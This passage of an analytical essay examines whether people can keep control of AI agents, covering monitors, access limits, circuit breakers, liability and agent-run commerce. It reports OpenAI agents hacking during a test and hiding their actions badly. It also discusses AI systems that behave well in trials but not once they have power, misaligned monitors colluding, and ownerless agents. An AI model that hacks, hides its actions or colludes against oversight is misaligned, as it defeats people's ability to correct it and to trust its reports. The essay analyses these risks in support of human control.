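Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but there is much less evidence for it. They complain that in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a well-known set of tests, the people the AI tried to persuade stood to lose nothing or only something small, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. People often give to charity anyway. In a proper experiment, researchers would have to use AI to persuade people to do something that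 harmed them, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow that.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI has not manipulated elections in the way many people predicted, but that the harm from flattering chatbots, including what some call "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. They had also left open how much to allow for human persuaders' limited patience. I think this matters a great deal, because a chatbot can talk to millions of people for as long as they like. It could do more harm than any human persuader even if it were no more persuasive in a single conversation.

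### Between trusting the model and approving every action

In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word broadly, for all the ways people limit, check, reverse or stop what AI does. At one extreme, people leave safety decisions to an aligned model, and at the other, a person approves every action. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this person either approves actions without properly checking them or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs almost 17 hours to review them.

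They put more hope in methods that lie between these extremes, many of which come from cybersecurity and the engineering of safe systems. Each has its own weak point:

| Method | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Experts test the system before release and at intervals afterwards | The system may behave differently between tests |
| Monitoring | Software or staff watch the system, and a person steps in when something looks wrong | False alarms teach people to ignore it |
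| Least privilege | The agent gets only the access its task needs | Wider access makes the agent more useful |
| Circuit breakers | Operations stop automatically at a set limit | Somebody has to choose the right limit beforehand |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what the agent did | Nobody can undo a leak |

Monitoring can become a rubber stamp, unlike least privilege and circuit breakers, which don't depend on anyone paying attention to each action. Suppose two of the agent's 2,000 daily actions are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The reviewer then gets about 22 alarms a day, which take 11 minutes to check, compared with 17 hours for all 2,000 actions. But only one alarm in 12 is real, and after a few weeks a bored reviewer may dismiss them all. Epic's sepsis tool similarly overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

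Competition can weaken any of these methods. A firm that gives its agent every password may get more done than a careful rival until something goes wrong. The essay's example of a successful circuit breaker, in stock trading, came after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

### Whether firms will take the trouble

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI agents mainly because of market forces, with regulation in support. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo has had both the best safety record and the most success, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, where companies arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms and the market did not correct them, because it is very hard to trace a social harm to one company's product. By the same reasoning,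 the market is more likely to correct an agent that deletes its owner's files than one that slightly skews thousands of hiring decisions, since the second harm is harder to trace.

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. OpenAI could have used known methods to control its agents and did not. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves. They also say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that control will keep pace with capability only if people invest enough in it. Liability is not a drastic policy, so the original claim that control doesn't require drastic policy holds up. But market incentives were not enough to make OpenAI take those precautions, even though it was one of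 the companies best placed to do so.

The Hugging Face incident also challenges the idea that systems prove themselves on low-stakes work first. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, they expect its owners to shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. But OpenAI's agents did the hacking during a test. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation.

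A system might also behave well in trials and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and say that developers have an advantage because they can examine the inside of a model. They also take some comfort from the 2026 incidents, because the agents were bad at hiding what they had done and the public found out while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. This is good evidence about agents that hide their actions badly, but a list of known incidents would leave out misbehaviour that was better hidden. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

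### A much more capable adversary

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable early on. In one version of the story in *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps buy humanity enough time to survive. But Alexander and his colleagues think control will fail against AI far more capable than people. They illustrate this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password will probably stop any attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing will stop.

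They argue that ordinary computer security works because people can be certain that some of their software is trustworthy, most attackers have limited resources, and hackers cannot overthrow the legal system. None of these conditions would hold against a hostile superintelligence. Spy agencies face opponents more like a superintelligence, so they care whether their own agents are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment.

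The comparison to spy agencies also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because agencies don't rely on loyalty alone. They give each officer only the secrets the job requires, in case they have misjudged that officer. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having language models judge whether proposed actions are safe, and having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. This assumes that the systems doing the checking are friendly. Cotra objected in her conversation with Narayanan that misaligned systems might work together against people, so some could not be trusted to keep others in check. Whether AI ever becomes as formidable as Alexander expects depends largely on recursive self-improvement, but the assumption about friendly systems could fail much sooner.

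The objection matters because layers of checking work best when they fail independently. If two monitors each miss one cheat in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss only one in a hundred. If they always make the same mistakes, the second monitor adds nothing. So a firm that uses one AI system to monitor another should test whether the two make the same mistakes and keep some controls, such as limits on access, that no model can get around through persuasion.

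### Supervision as work

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs before it were manual, whereas factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring and programming machines. Specifying a task is also harder than it sounds, as people who outsource software development find.

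The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has heard no explanation of why AI could not do anything a person can, "including manage other AIs". Companies could pay people to be recorded doing a job, then train a model on the recordings. If AI does every job better than people, and jobs go to whoever does them better, AI will also take any new jobs it creates. This is a strong objection to the idea that supervision will stay human because it is difficult, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves propose that AI should do some of the supervising. Their better argument is that somebody has to answer for the result, and a firm cannot pass that responsibility to a model just because the model is good at finding mistakes. But one person can answer for many agents, so this protects human control more than it protects jobs.

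Narayanan had predicted that the market would favour supervision, but by October 2026 he was also calling for changes in AI research. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Narayanan argue that economic incentives and the culture of computer science push too much research towards replacing people. They want researchers to build "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions and uncertainties as they work and respond quickly enough for a real exchange. They compare using a slow agent to working with a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question, which they say would be delegation at best.

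Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that coding agents produced finished programs without readable source code. Programmers would probably find such agents dystopian, because they could not inspect or change the work. Unger and Narayanan think other professions are in roughly that position now, since law and medicine have no large public record of how people do the work step by step. Companies are already collecting such records to automate jobs. These records could train either the agents that Unger and Narayanan want or the AI managers that theahura expects, and which of them companies build will depend largely on what customers buy.

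Competition could make supervision an empty job, even at the top of a company. Cotra asked Narayanan about a world in which people are "CEOs on paper" and let AI make every decision because their competitors do. "I think we're definitely headed for that world", he answered, adding that he was not sure it was a safety risk. He compared this reliance on AI to companies' reliance on the internet, which no firm can now do without, and expected human work to shift to whatever AI still could not do. He thought no one could yet usefully reason about companies run entirely by AI. A year later, he described a future in which AI owns and runs companies as dystopian.

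The comparison with the internet leaves out the hard part, which is that AI can recommend decisions such as a merger. A chief executive who always defers to AI can still switch it off, much as shareholders can dismiss a board they never question. To use that power well, the executive would need some independent way to recognise bad advice, and the company would have to survive while its rivals kept deferring to AI. Without these conditions, access limits and circuit breakers might still stop the AI from stealing data or emptying an account, but no person would really be deciding what the company does.

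## Agents that buy, sell and handle money

If people keep control of AI agents, an agent that trades is a tool of whoever deploys it. That person or organization sets the budget, owns what the agent buys, answers for its mistakes, and is subject to the ordinary law of contract, fraud and competition. This is an inference, because Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute mentions money mainly when it lists financial controls among the existing checks on important decisions that would also protect against misaligned AI.

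Developers sometimes train an agent by trial and error to maximise a single number over a long period, and such agents are notorious for finding shortcuts. One agent in a boat-racing game circled the same targets for points and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents of this kind to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real situations. Their prediction bears directly on trading, because profit is also a single number. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) give the example of a general instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, which the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed as a test in 2023.

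### Agents for users and agents for platforms

Kapoor comes closer to the subject in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), written with Kolt, a legal scholar, and Lazar, a philosopher. The paper contrasts platform agents with agent advocates. A platform agent belongs to a company such as Amazon or Google, stands between buyers and sellers, and serves the company's interests. An agent advocate represents only its user, as a lawyer represents a client, and might run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud.

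If someone asks a platform agent to find a washing machine, the agent could favour a manufacturer that pays the platform a commission, and a user who has stopped shopping around would be unlikely to notice. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, because the platform companies already have the users and the data, and need to earn back the billions they have invested in models. Users would also find it hard to leave an agent that had handled their affairs for years, since a new one would know nothing about them.

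Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections. People may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, as they do with chatbots. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, and a company that starts out selling loyal agents may change its mind. They answer that there is a spectrum between platform agents and agents loyal to the user, and that policy can push agents towards the user's end with capable open models, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out rival agents.

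Both kinds of agent are consistent with "AI as Normal Technology", since a person or an organisation controls each of them. But a shopper may believe an agent acts for them when it acts for the platform. AI could remain a tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, and still leave most shoppers worse represented than they are now.

### Contracts that nobody read

American law dealt with contracts made by software long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about the terms. The drafters' official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its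 own. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

This is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, and Hadfield and Koh explain where it may fail. Few legal systems hold people liable for things they could not foresee or prevent. A principal is also normally liable only for what the agent had, or reasonably appeared to have, authority to do. An instruction like "Go make $1 million" has almost no clear scope, unlike "Buy two printer cartridges", so a court would struggle to decide whether it covered a strange purchase. Hadfield and Koh think new liability rules will probably be necessary.

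The 1999 act also lets people undo some mistaken transactions, for instance when someone types 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order. But this covers an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's program, so it would not clearly help a user whose own agent ordered 100.

Payment companies have the narrower problem of proving what the user authorised. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, does this with "mandates", digitally signed statements that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the user signs a cart mandate listing the exact goods and the price. If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand that sets out what the agent may buy, at what price and under what conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took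 part. In a dispute, the merchant can then produce the user's signed instruction.

A mandate proves permission and nothing more. Someone who signs for "running shoes under $120" has authorised a $119 pair that they will hate.

### Three agents

The table applies four questions to three agents. The answers mostly come from ordinary legal principles and are not Narayanan and Kapoor's own.

| | Shopping agent with a spending limit | Agent that runs a shop and sets prices | Agent with a crypto wallet that nobody directs |
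|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it? | The shopper | The shop's owner, in general terms | Nobody now, though somebody launched it |
| Who owns the money and goods? | The shopper | The shop's owner | Unclear in law; in practice, whoever controls the wallet's key |
| Who is liable? | The shopper, for purchases within the mandate | The owner, with doubts about what the owner could not foresee | Whoever launched it, if anyone can find them |
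| Who can stop it? | The shopper, the bank or the retailer | The owner | The company hosting its server, or its model's provider |

The shopping agent comes closest to the essay's picture, but the spending limit protects the shopper less than it seems to, because it stops runaway spending but not a disloyal agent that overpays within the limit. If the limit is $200 a week and the agent pays $10 more than it needs to every week, the shopper loses $520 a year without the agent ever reaching the limit.

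The retailer can also refuse to deal with the agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. A federal court in northern California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. According to Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, the standard taking shape in that case requires permission from both the user and the platform. So customers who can buy from Amazon themselves might not be allowed to have an agent do it for them.

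Pattison, Kolt, Lazar and their colleagues think this is the wrong rule. They argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, provided the agent identifies itself and whom it acts for. Platforms should block agents only to prevent concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means. Retailers do have some legitimate complaints, because some early AI agents ignored websites' published instructions to automated visitors and disguised themselves to avoid being blocked. Courts have also sided with websites. In 2000, eBay won a court order against an auction-comparison company whose software generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic.

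Pattison and colleagues believe that in late 2025 lack of permission replaced lack of ability as the main obstacle to agents on the web. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the limits on AI's effects lie largely outside the model. But the obstacle also protects the platforms whose power Kapoor wants agents to weaken.

### An agent as shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers over the office chat system and asked people to do the physical work. Anthropic, which called the experiment Project Vend, reported that the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told them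 to pay into an account that did not exist. It also failed to take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models, better record-keeping and a checklist to follow before quoting a price, the shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. But Claudius was ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered later, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

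In the first phase, the agent was more ineffective than dangerous, and the owner bore the loss, as the essay would predict. The second phase went better partly because of ordinary business procedure, which also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But the shop was tiny, many of its customers were trying to fool the agent for fun, and both phases used models that are now well out of date, so the results reveal little about what a competent shopkeeping agent would do.

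A competent agent raises a different problem. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which separate pricing programs, each working only for its own seller, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. There is also evidence of this from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the programs explore too little. A program cuts its price early on, does badly, and never cuts it again, so everyone's prices stay high.

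Each owner in such a market could switch the agent off at any time, but has no reason to, because the agent is making money at the customers' expense. Competition law mostly targets agreements between rivals, and these owners never agreed on anything. The harm is also hard to trace to any one seller, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that market forces failed to correct social media under the same condition. The market as a whole can therefore produce a bad result even when humans control each agent, and regulators would have to provide the remedy.

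### An agent without a principal

Some people want to build agents that have no principal. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents with identities "independent of any human operator" that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, own assets and build reputations as "genuine economic peers to humans". No central bank can freeze an account on a cryptocurrency's ledger, and anyone who has a wallet's secret key can move its money.

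Such an agent would still depend on people, because it needs a server, a model and sellers who accept its currency. A hosting company can switch off the server, and the model's developer can cut off access unless the agent runs on an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded. Two of Kapoor's aims conflict here. Agent advocates need open models and private computing so that no platform can turn them against their users, but these would also make an ownerless agent harder to stop.

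As a partial solution, Kapoor and colleagues propose that agents carry credentials, including an identifier that links their actions to a person or company "who can be held to account". Clearinghouses would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion, and could refuse to deal with any agent without credentials. This is the closest Kapoor comes to proposing that every trading agent must have a principal. Kapoor and colleagues admit that credentials would not stop malicious users. An ownerless agent with money could also pay somebody to let it use their name.

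Hadfield and Koh describe registering an agent to a legally responsible human as one route to accountability. Another is to make the agent itself a legal person, which could sue and be sued and would have to hold assets that a court could seize. Such an agent could still earn money for humans, just as a corporation, which is a legal person with its own property, earns money for its shareholders. The agent would become an independent economic participant only if no human had a claim on its profits.

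### What others expect of agent markets

A very large number of agents would not by itself contradict the essay. Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab expects billions or trillions of them, with one for every person, company, car and fridge, according to MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* (2026). If a fridge's agent orders milk with the owner's money, it is still acting for the owner. Even if agents made most of the world's purchases, this would show how much people delegate, not that agents had begun to trade for themselves.

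*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, describes a similar arrangement. In its hypothetical example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way, receives a payment in a special agent currency, and later spends it on something its user cares about more. The assistants earn, hold and spend money only on behalf of their users.

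Tomašev and colleagues worry about how closely such a market connects to the human economy. They call a connected market "permeable" and expect a large, permeable one to emerge without anyone designing it. Given the 2010 Flash Crash, they fear that a sudden crash among agents could then spread to everyone else. They also cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals, so people who could afford the best agents would build up an advantage over thousands of small transactions. Since people often could not intervene in time, they want safeguards in place beforehand. All of this could happen in the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and the proposed remedy resembles their own.

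Hadfield and Koh add that even loyal agents might distort a market, because agents sometimes misjudge what their users want, and agents running on the same model may make the same mistake. If 10,000 agents each misjudge a product's value by about $10, in random directions, their average error is only about ten cents, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of agents. If they all run on the same model and overvalue the product by $10, the average error stays at $10, and the price no longer reflects what people want. Using many different models, as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, would help.

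One model that Hadfield and Koh discuss contradicts the essay. Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes consider machines that can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish ordinary machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over. In every stable outcome, AI then produces only more AI and people consume nothing. This result requires that nobody can spot and remove the mutants, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect owners to notice and shut down machines that do not do their job.

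### Amodei's economy of AI systems

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes further than the economists in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He starts from a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In a passage quoted on societas.online, he says that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, the remaining 10% will make people more productive and expand to employ almost everyone. But in the long run he expects AI to become so effective and cheap that this stops being true, and then "our current economic setup will no longer make sense".

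Amodei suggests two possible replacements for the current economic system. One is a large universal basic income, though he doubts it would be enough. The other is a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would give people resources according to what the systems judged worth rewarding. Those judgements would ultimately derive from human values. He presents this AI economy as one guess among several.

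In that economy, AI systems would decide what people receive, so even generous systems would no longer be anyone's tools in the essay's sense. Amodei's expectation about work also conflicts with the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a task is automated, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines do not yet do, so human labour could still be needed even if AI one day does everything people do now. The two views conflict less directly on timing, because Amodei is describing the long run, which Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict.

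### Losing influence while every agent has an owner

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy without any AI system rebelling or owning anything. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. The economy mostly serves people because they do the work and spend the wages. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and so does the influence of the people who earned them.

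Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. For example, if household spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, households' share of all spending would fall from 70% to 14%, and the rest might go to computing and other things that AI systems need. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", but their argument also works if every agent has an owner who leaves the decisions to it because rivals do the same.

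The argument needs AI to keep improving until it can replace most labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That is a fair objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, though rapid progress since 2025 has made the assumption easier to accept.

Narayanan and Kapoor share part of the worry. They say their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism", and they consider risks such as growing inequality extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent and even end in human extinction.

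Narayanan and Kapoor expect costly mistakes to stop firms from handing too much control to AI agents, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose to competitors that don't.

Which of them is right depends on how often agents make mistakes and how much is at stake. Suppose it costs $5 to have a manager check an order, a bad order loses $1,000, and the manager catches every mistake. The check pays for itself if the agent gets more than one order in 200 wrong. If the agent gets only one in 1,000 wrong, the check saves just $1 on average, so a firm that keeps it will be at a disadvantage. At that error rate, the same check would save $100 on average for a contract where a mistake would lose $100,000.

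As agents become more reliable, firms would have good reason to keep people in charge of large decisions and stop supervising small ones. That would fit much of what Narayanan and Kapoor predict about control. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that an economy serves people mostly through their everyday choices about what to buy and where to work. If agents take over the everyday buying, shops will compete for the agents' purchases. People will then keep their influence only if the agents act in their interests and they still have money to spend.
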